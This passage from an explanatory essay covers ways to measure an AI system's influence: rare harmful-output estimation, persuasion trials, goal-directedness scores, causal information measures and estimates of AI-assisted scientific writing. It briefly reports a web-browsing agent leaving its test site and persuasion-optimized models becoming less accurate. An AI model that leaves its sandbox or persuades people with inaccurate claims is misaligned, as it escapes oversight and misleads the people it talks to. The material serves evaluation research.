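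Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so half the time. If the copy makes all harmful answers more probable by the same factor, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 answers are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. If we sampled the original 500 times instead, we would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers.

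Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched such brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), applied the same idea to inputs, sampling prompts that made a rare output more likely.

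The correction also works for whole episodes with an agent, because the environment's unknown probabilities cancel in the ratio, as they did in the KL bound. But the evaluator would have to let the less safe copy act, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The ratio for a long episode is the product of many per-step ratios, so a few runs can dominate the average. If the copy causes harm in a different way from the original, the estimate will usually be too low.

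The alternative is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that the model misbehaves on each of several hundred test prompts. They take the ten highest values and plot −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts one would need to find a value that high. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten (3.3 bits) of the truth, which is accurate enough to be useful. However, the method assumes that the line stays straight and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and the test data can't confirm either assumption.

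### What a persuasion trial measures

Researchers who study persuasion can't return a person to an earlier state and rerun a conversation, so they randomly assign people to different conversations and compare the group averages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

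Compared with the control group, randomly chosen crowd workers raised agreement by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI models by about 12.9. The debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn performance bonuses. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so the experiment also identified speed and length as things a developer could restrict.

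In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI conversations nor the fundraiser conversations had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

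These effects are tiny when measured in bits. If conversations with a model raise support for a party from 50% to 60%, the divergence is

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.03 bits per person

Yet a change of this size across an electorate would turn a tie into a landslide. The election result would go from an even chance to near certainty, which would count for only 1 bit, compared with 10 bits for the odd but harmless email greeting described earlier. An experiment with about 390 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change in support.

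The trial's own figures are similar. Among participants who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the type of persuader. If human persuaders are the default, the difference is 0.06 to 0.2 bits.

Adding up the bits over all voters gives an election a larger total, but that total still doesn't reflect how much anyone cares about the change. For a million people who decide independently, roughly 0.03 bits each comes to about 29,000 bits, the same total as for 2,900 emails that each use the odd greeting. Somebody has to judge separately how much each change matters.

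An outcome chosen because it is easy to measure can also mislead. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people about real petitions and let them sign. In two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation remains possible. Stronger evidence is that giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. An evaluator who measured only opinions would have misjudged which strategies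 best produce political action.

### Testing whether a model pursues a given goal

An evaluator may also want to know whether a model is trying to bring about a chosen outcome or merely happens to do so. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which scores how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random:

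MEG = max over π′ of the average of Σ [ln π′(action | situation) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

The sum is over the agent's decisions, and the average is over its own behavior. The candidates π′ are model policies for pursuing the goal with different degrees of competence. For each achievable level of expected utility, they include the most random policy that reaches it, so the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and how well the agent achieves it.

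In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and gives the mouse's actions an average log-probability of −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. A mouse that always avoided it would score the same, because its behavior is just as predictable from the location of the cheese.

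For an agent that makes a series of decisions, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a utility function and a starting value of β, the strength with which a Boltzmann-rational agent prefers better actions.
2. Work backward from the last decision to find how such an agent would behave.
3. Compare the utility it would earn with what the real agent earns. If the real agent earns more, raise β; if it earns less, lower β. Repeat until the two match.
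4. Average the log-probabilities that this model policy gives to the real agent's actions, and subtract the figure for random guessing.

If the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts both the network and β to predict the agent as well as possible. The search may miss the best utility function, so the result is a lower bound on MEG for that class of goals.

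The formula also implies that MEG can't exceed the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a random one. The difference between MEG and this divergence is the part of the agent's behavior that the goal doesn't explain. A language model's text is extremely far from random, but most of the divergence comes from grammar and vocabulary, and only a little may relate to obtaining refunds.

The score therefore depends heavily on which goals the evaluator supplies. If goals may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because the evaluator can always suppose that the agent wanted to do exactly what it did. Yudkowsky's measure had the same problem with strings of coin flips. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be misleadingly low if the supplied goals leave out what the agent is pursuing. They tested the method only on a small grid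 world, and the calculation may be infeasible in large environments.

Researchers have tested language models with a simpler score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities on a task:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In one task, a model gets three to five blocks and has to stack two of them into the tallest possible tower. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the measuring tool is noisy. To estimate how tall a tower the model's abilities allow, the researchers separately ask it to find the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated agent's 18 cm and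 the model's 17 cm, the model's score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.67.

Most of the eight models tested, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait.

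A high score doesn't imply a large influence, since a weak agent that does its best also scores 1. The test also covers only goals stated in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues note, a model that stops measuring early may be following a trained preference for short answers, so its apparent lack of goal-directedness could be the pursuit of another goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports behavior that the stated goal didn't explain. The open model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through grid mazes to a target. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still reached the target 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model reached the target would have missed its tendency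 to go for the key.

The researchers also trained small networks, called *probes*, to read the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Comparing an agent's moves with its internal map can help distinguish an agent that has a different goal from one that represents its location incorrectly. So far, this has been practical in a setting where the researchers knew exactly what the map should contain.

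### A graded scale of impact

Regulators may not need a precise number. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale of *efficacy* from E.0 to E.5 that combines how much control an agent has over its environment with how consequential that environment is.

| Environment | No control (observes only) | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
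|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Constrained agents have small, local and usually temporary effects. Agents with intermediate control make substantial and lasting changes, and those with comprehensive control come close to controlling the whole environment. In a mediated environment, an agent can affect the world only through people, as a chatbot does when it persuades a voter. In a physical environment, it acts on material objects directly.

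The second dimension corrects a weakness of measures in bits. Full control of ten switches gives 10 bits of empowerment whether the switches belong to a video game or a power station, but the scale assigns E.3 to the first and E.5 to the second. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment could measure the first dimension, with the levels separated at 0.33 and 0.67 on a range from 0 to 1. Empowerment in bits can be much larger than 1, so an evaluator would first have to divide it by some maximum, such as the logarithm of the number of states the environment can be in. The result would then depend on how finely the evaluator distinguished those states.

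The categories also leave out a common kind of agent, such as one that pays refunds or trades shares through software. These agents act on the real world without human help but don't handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels as heuristics for use before deployment, to be refined for particular industries. The levels are useful for deciding which agents need closer testing, but they can't show whether a new model has more influence than the last one if both are at E.3.

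### Effects that nobody listed

The main objection to measuring chosen outcomes is that people can list only the effects they think of. An agent tested on refunds might also lead clerks to stop checking receipts, and even an accurate count of refunds wouldn't reveal that. By contrast, empowerment can be measured without a list of goals, and it rose when a web-browsing agent left its test site.

Persuasion research provides another example. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Special training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which the researchers found only because they checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims as well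 as recording people's opinions.

Supporters of measuring chosen outcomes can reply that using a long list of outcomes weakens the result only slightly. Suppose an evaluator names 1,000 events in advance and wants 95% confidence in all the limits at once. If an event never occurs in N = 3,000 default runs, the upper limit on its default probability rises from 3/N, the limit for a single event, to 9.9/N. The most optimization the evaluator can certify then falls from about 10 bits to 8.2.

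Evaluators can also use the data to find outcomes to measure. They can use half of the runs to train a classifier that distinguishes runs with the model from default runs, then test it on the other half. The classifier's label is an outcome with two possible values. If it labels 90% of the model's runs and 5% of the default runs as the model's, the divergence is at least 3.4 bits, before allowing for sampling error. People can then read the runs to find out what differs. The classifier may well rely on the odd greeting at first, in which case they would have to remove the greetings and train it again.

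Effects in the distant future are harder to test, but evaluators can sometimes watch for the steps that lead to them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant target only through certain intermediate variables, its MEG for goals about those variables is at least as high as for goals about the target. An evaluator who worries about what an agent might do next year could therefore look at what it does to passwords, money and computing power this week. However, the theorem applies only if the intermediate variables carry the agent's whole effect on the target, and a list as short as passwords, money and computing power rarely covers all of it.

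Measuring total information still requires choosing what to record, and no estimator can find the agent's effect on the clerks' habits if those habits don't appear in the data. Even if they do appear, the theorems on sampling limit how much of the total anyone can certify, and a large total wouldn't show whether the agent had changed the clerks' habits or only its own greetings. The objection therefore supports recording more and searching the records for surprises, but it gives little reason to prefer a single total.

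## How the choice of outcomes, default and causal test changes the answer

Two evaluators with unlimited data on the same agent can still disagree about how much it influenced its environment. They may divide up the outcomes differently, compare the agent with different defaults, or disagree about which changes it caused.

### Units, bins and embeddings

For a quantity that varies continuously, such as a response time, the formula for entropy becomes an integral over the probability density f:

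h(X) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

This *differential entropy* depends on the units. If a response time is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 second, its density in seconds is 1 and its differential entropy is 0 bits. In milliseconds, the density is 1/1,000 and the entropy is 9.97 bits. In minutes, the density is 60 and the entropy is −5.9 bits.

Units cancel when an evaluator subtracts one entropy from another, but other changes of scale don't. Suppose an agent lays out square advertisements. By default, the side is equally likely to be any length up to 1 meter, and the agent lowers the maximum to half a meter. The entropy of the side falls by 1 bit, while the entropy of the area falls by 2 bits, although side and area describe the same square. The KL divergence is 1 bit whether the evaluator uses side or area. Reversible changes of scale don't affect mutual information either.

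Sorting a continuous quantity into bins avoids negative entropies, but each halving of the bin width adds about 1 bit to the entropy. The KL divergence usually converges as the bins shrink, unless the model produces an exact value. Suppose a backup job starts at a random time of day by default, and an agent always starts it at exactly noon. The divergence is 4.6 bits with hourly bins, 10.5 bits with one-minute bins and 16.4 bits with one-second bins, and it keeps growing as the bins shrink further.

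Merging outcomes cannot raise the KL divergence or the mutual information, because of the data processing inequality, but it can reduce them to zero. Suppose that by default a clerk sends a short or a long letter and grants or refuses a refund, with all four combinations equally likely. An agent always sends the long letter and still grants half of the requests. The KL divergence of its outcomes from the default is 1 bit. An evaluator who records only the length of the letter still gets 1 bit, but one who records only the refund decision gets zero.

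Merging outcomes can raise or lower the entropy reduction. Suppose the clerk grants half of all requests, with one standard letter for each decision, while the agent grants every request and alternates between two letters. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so the reduction is zero. If the evaluator merges the agent's two letters into "granted", the reduction becomes 1 bit.

An *embedding*, the list of numbers a network assigns to a text, groups outcomes in a less visible way. Two letters with the same numbers count as one outcome, and two with nearly the same numbers are hard for an estimator to separate. An embedding that captures mainly topic and tone may assign nearly the same numbers to "refund $100" and "refund $1,000", but very different numbers to a friendly letter and a curt one. An agent that increases refunds tenfold would then seem to have almost no influence, while one that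 only softens the tone would seem to have a lot.

The amount of text in each record can also change the answer. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found that the entropy of the agents' vocabulary depended strongly on how many words each observation contained, and therefore recalculated the entropy from equal numbers of words.

### A fixed description or a learned one

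One way to choose the outcomes is to publish a fixed list or embedding and use it for every model. Anyone can then repeat the measurement, results from different years are comparable, and a developer can't pick a flattering description after seeing the data. The alternative is to train a network to learn which differences matter. This may reveal effects that nobody listed, but if the network is retrained for each new model, a difference between two models' results may come from the retraining rather than from the models.

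Studies of academic writing provide some evidence on this choice. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore", and researchers use these *marker words* to estimate how many papers had a model's help. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, analyzed 207,111 papers. A quick version of their calculation, using 38 marker words from studies of other fields, gave an estimate of 67% for 2025. They also screened astronomy papers from 2023 and 2024 for words whose use had risen at least 60% above trend and had spread across all eight subfields. Using the resulting 34 words gave an estimate of 80%.

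The error ranges of these two figures overlap, but Saad and Ting's explanation that a borrowed list misses some of the use is plausible. The learned list also reflects more than chance variation, since 32 of its 34 words were still more than 20% above trend in 2025 and 2026, which were not used to select the words.

Fixed lists of marker words also go out of date. In the astronomy papers, "delve" declined after mid-2024, once people knew it as a sign of AI, while "underscore" kept rising. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as unassisted ones in early 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. An evaluator who assumed a constant ratio would have mistaken this change for a fall in AI use.

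An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both approaches by learning the description from some of the data, freezing and publishing it, and measuring with the rest. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) does this by choosing marker words from half of the journals and counting them in the other half. For agents, evaluators could test which description works better by planting changes of known size in recorded runs, such as altered payment amounts, and checking which description detects them.

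### No model, an older model or a person

Suppose a new support agent resolves 92% of requests within a day. The table shows how far this one outcome diverges from three possible defaults.

| Default | Resolved within a day by default | Divergence, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody handles the requests | 5% | 3.6 |
| The previous model | 85% | 0.03 |
| A human clerk | 90% | 0.003 |

The largest figure is about 1,000 times the smallest. A realistic version of "no model", the seemingly obvious default for measuring an agent's total effect, turns into one of the other defaults, because a real company would hire someone or go back to its old software rather than leave its queue untouched. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that specifying the default is the entire problem, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. This slightly overstates the problem,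 since an evaluator with a sandbox can run the default, but it is nearly right for an agent that already works in the real world.

The previous model is the most convenient default because it can run in the same sandbox and its developer knows its probabilities. It is suitable for deciding whether to release an update, but it can hide gradual change. Suppose a harmful event occurs on 1% of runs with the first version of a model, and each of six updates doubles the rate until it reaches 64%. No version diverges from its predecessor by more than 0.31 bits on this event, but the last diverges from the first by 3.3 bits. A developer who compares each model with its predecessor should therefore also keep one old model as a permanent reference.

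A human default is useful for estimating what automation changes. The evaluator has to decide which people to compare with, and whether they get the same time and number of attempts as the AI. In the randomized persuasion trials, the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the AI kept to human speed and length. An agent may write letters much like a clerk's but send 10,000 a day instead of 50, so comparing individual letters would miss most of its effect.

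Measures based on utility also need a reference point for zero utility. Suppose the score is the base-2 log of the model's expected utility divided by the default's, with both measured from the worst outcome on the list. If expected utility is 50 points under the default and 100 under the model, the score is 1 bit. Adding an impossible disaster a million points worse to the list raises these figures to 1,000,050 and 1,000,100, and the score falls to about 0.00007 bits, although the outcomes that can actually happen are the same.

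The utility-based measure in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also depends on the worst outcome, as the switch panel showed. Using the default's average utility as the zero point instead would make both formulas divide by zero. Whoever lists the outcomes can therefore change such a score at will, unless everyone agrees on the worst outcome in advance.

No experiment can show which default is correct, because using a different default means asking a different question. But an evaluator can score the same runs against several defaults and check whether the ranking of the models changes. If it does, a claim that one model has more influence than another needs to state which default was used.

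### Shared information without influence

A perfect weather forecast shares a lot of information with the weather but has no influence on it. If it rains on half of all days, at random, the forecast and the weather share 1 bit per day. Replacing the forecasts with coin flips would reduce the shared information to zero without changing the weather. An agent that notes "this customer will probably cancel" can likewise get a high score by predicting the outcome without influencing it.

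Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the problem to tracking water in a river. Engineers add a dye that isn't normally found there and look for it downstream. *Information flow* applies the same idea to actions. It replaces p(x|a), the probability of outcome x on occasions when action a happens to occur, with p(x|do(a)), its probability when someone forces action a:

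I(A→X) = Σ p(a) Σ p(x|do(a)) log₂ [ p(x|do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(x|do(a′)) ]

Forcing a forecast of rain leaves the chance of rain unchanged, so the ratio is always 1 and the flow is zero. Another version holds other variables fixed while forcing the action.

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) compares the real distribution with the one that would result if the outcome depended on random actions instead of the real ones. Each action would be as frequent as before, but unrelated to the situation. *Causal strength* is the KL divergence between the real distribution and this hypothetical one. In the paper's example, older people request a vaccine more often, but it also fails more often in older people. The hypothetical distribution comes from giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random. If nothing affects both the action and the outcome, and the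 action is the outcome's only recorded cause, causal strength equals the mutual information between them.

An example adapted from Ay and Polani shows how much these measures can differ. A customer is equally likely to want to keep or cancel an order. The agent sends the matching command, and the customer also clicks the matching button. The table gives values in bits for three ways the order system could work. The flow is the version that holds the button fixed.

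| What decides the order | Mutual information of command and result | Information flow | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's command | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Command and button if they agree, otherwise a coin flip | 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| The customer's button | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logs are the same in all three cases because the command and the button always match, so no estimator could find the agent's influence from them. Janzing and colleagues make the same point more generally. We can't learn from observation what happens under combinations of causes that never occur, even if we know which variables affect which.

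Mutual information can also miss real influence. Suppose a fault flips a switch in half of all runs, and an agent always flips it back. The switch always ends in the right position, so its final state shares no information with the agent's action. But if the agent acted at random, the switch would be wrong half the time, so the causal strength is 1 bit. Information flow is zero here even with the fault held fixed, because the agent then always takes the same action. Janzing and colleagues object to information flow for this reason. Researchers are still revising these definitions, and *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) proposes another.

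### When random actions are enough

In a sandbox, the evaluator can choose the agent's actions at random. Nothing else then affects the choice, so any information that action and outcome share must come from the action's influence on the outcome. The evaluator has to restore the whole environment before each run, including caches and stored memories. The evaluator also has to draw actions in realistic proportions, because the influence of random keystrokes would reveal little about the influence of a model's emails.

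The evaluator should also record the situation before each action. If actions are randomized in the faulty switch example, the switch ends up wrong half the time whether or not the agent flips it, so action and final position still share no information. The evaluator finds the 1 bit only by analyzing runs with and without the fault separately.

Language models provide some of this randomness themselves. A model that samples its tokens with fresh random numbers may act differently in two runs with the same context, purely by chance. An evaluator who accounts for the full context can therefore treat each choice as a small randomized experiment, even in logs from real use.

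If a model has hidden memory, its outputs can share information with outcomes they didn't cause. Suppose half of a support bot's customers are angry, and the bot has stored which ones and apologizes only to them. The angry customers leave bad reviews and the others don't. The apology and the review then share 1 bit of information, even if the apology has no effect on anyone. Users' choices can create the same problem. If people regenerate an answer until they like it, and the log keeps only the last version, the logged answers will match what the users already wanted.

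If the log includes the common cause, the evaluator may be able to adjust for it, as *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* explains. In the bot example, adjusting requires comparing apologies with other replies among equally angry customers, then averaging over the groups. The bot's log doesn't allow this comparison because the bot always apologizes to angry customers and never to calm ones. The best way to test whether logs are good enough is to randomize a small share of real actions, where this is safe, and check whether the estimate from the logs matches the estimate from the randomized actions.

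### One history and many copies

Once millions of people use a model, an evaluator can't rerun history without it, and other things change at the same time. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, lists four changes that overlapped: the conference nearly tripled in size, its authors turned over, its topics shifted toward AI, and AI writing tools appeared. The study can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the growth.

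Many copies of a model also act at once, so their effects spill over to people who don't use it. Someone who never opens a chatbot still reads text that others wrote with one, so they are not a clean control. People change how they work once they have a model, which makes a default from before its release less relevant over time.

The most detailed estimates at this scale concern scientific writing. In 2025, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* looked for words that had become unusually common in biomedical abstracts and concluded that language models had processed at least about 14% of those from 2024. In the latest update, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extend the method to the full text of 1.19 million papers:

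1. Start with 379 style words that rose sharply in 2024. For each word, find the share of papers that contain it.
2. Fit a straight line to the shares from 2018 to 2022 and extend it to 2025. This line is the default. For the word "these", it predicts 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but the true share was 50%.
3. Convert the difference into a share of assisted papers. If q is the observed share and p the predicted one, at least (q − p)/(1 − p) of the papers must have had a model's help. For "these", that is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.
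4. Repeat this for groups of words, counting papers that contain any word in the group, and take the highest result whose sampling error is small.

By this method, 89% of the papers and 68% of the abstracts from December 2025 showed signs of a model's help. The method doesn't distinguish a paper with one polished paragraph from one that is mostly machine-written, and it doesn't measure whether the model changed the paper's conclusions.

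The extra use of "these" amounts to a KL divergence of about 0.09 bits per abstract, if the straight line is right. This is a change in the world without any obvious optimization, since presumably nobody wanted the word to be more common.

The choice of outcome also matters here. Long texts offer more chances for a marker word to appear, so Holzwarth and colleagues also analyzed random 255-word excerpts. For December 2025, these excerpts gave 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

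Saad and Ting found that text length can badly distort the method. When they applied the same estimator to whole astronomy papers, marker words gave 47% for 2025, but neutral words such as "galaxy" and "observed" gave 51%. The typical paper had grown from about 4,500 to 6,400 words, so almost any word was more likely to appear at least once. The figure of 89% for whole biomedical papers could be distorted in the same way. The fixed-length excerpts don't have this problem, so their results are more trustworthy.

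Saad and Ting instead count marker words relative to the length of each paper. To learn what assisted writing looks like, they use 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a model. They tried three defaults for the years after 2020. When they assumed that the earlier upward trend in marker words continued, the estimate for 2025 was 54%, give or take 8 points. When they held the words at their 2020 level, the estimate was up to 26 points higher. The third default followed the drift of neutral words and gave an estimate in between. The choice of default mattered about three times as much as sampling error.

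Lee tested the default on 398,296 Korean abstracts by applying the method with groups of words to years before ChatGPT, when the true answer was zero. The method never gave more than 2.9 percentage points for those years. For 2026 it gave a lower bound of 33%, so the change is almost certainly real, but its size is much less certain. On the same abstracts, the best single word gave a lower bound of 16%, and Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gave 72%. When Lee kept only words that three language models all classed as style rather than subject matter, the 33% fell to 14.7%.

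*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares papers with text that a language model wrote for the purpose. The result depends on the choice of model and prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two such studies produced estimates of 35% and 18% for computer science abstracts from early 2024.

Word counts also miss changes in sentence structure. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) examined 638,937 preprint abstracts and found that after 2022, word length increased faster than before and sentences became less deeply nested. They deliberately don't attribute these changes to language models.

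### From text to speech

*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) notes that written records include AI-generated text, so changes in them don't show that people themselves write differently. Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers can't paste in AI-generated text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in 22.1 million words of conversational podcasts, with no consistent change in their synonyms, but did not determine the cause.

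Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 824,634 podcast episodes in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Their default is a *synthetic control*. For each word that ChatGPT favors, they built a weighted average of the frequencies of words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, weighted to closely match the favored word's frequency before ChatGPT's release. They then compared the favored word's frequency with this average after the release.

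In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% range of 22% to 63%. It later fell to 15% below the control, after the word had become known as a sign of AI and newer models had stopped favoring it. An evaluator who compared only the first and last months would have missed the rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common.

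Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may also have affected the words in the synthetic control. In a separate randomized experiment, they tested whether talking to a chatbot changes a person's choice of words. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

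The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary, at least for a few minutes. It can't show how much of the increase in the use of these words on podcasts came from people who talked to ChatGPT rather than people who picked up the words from each other.
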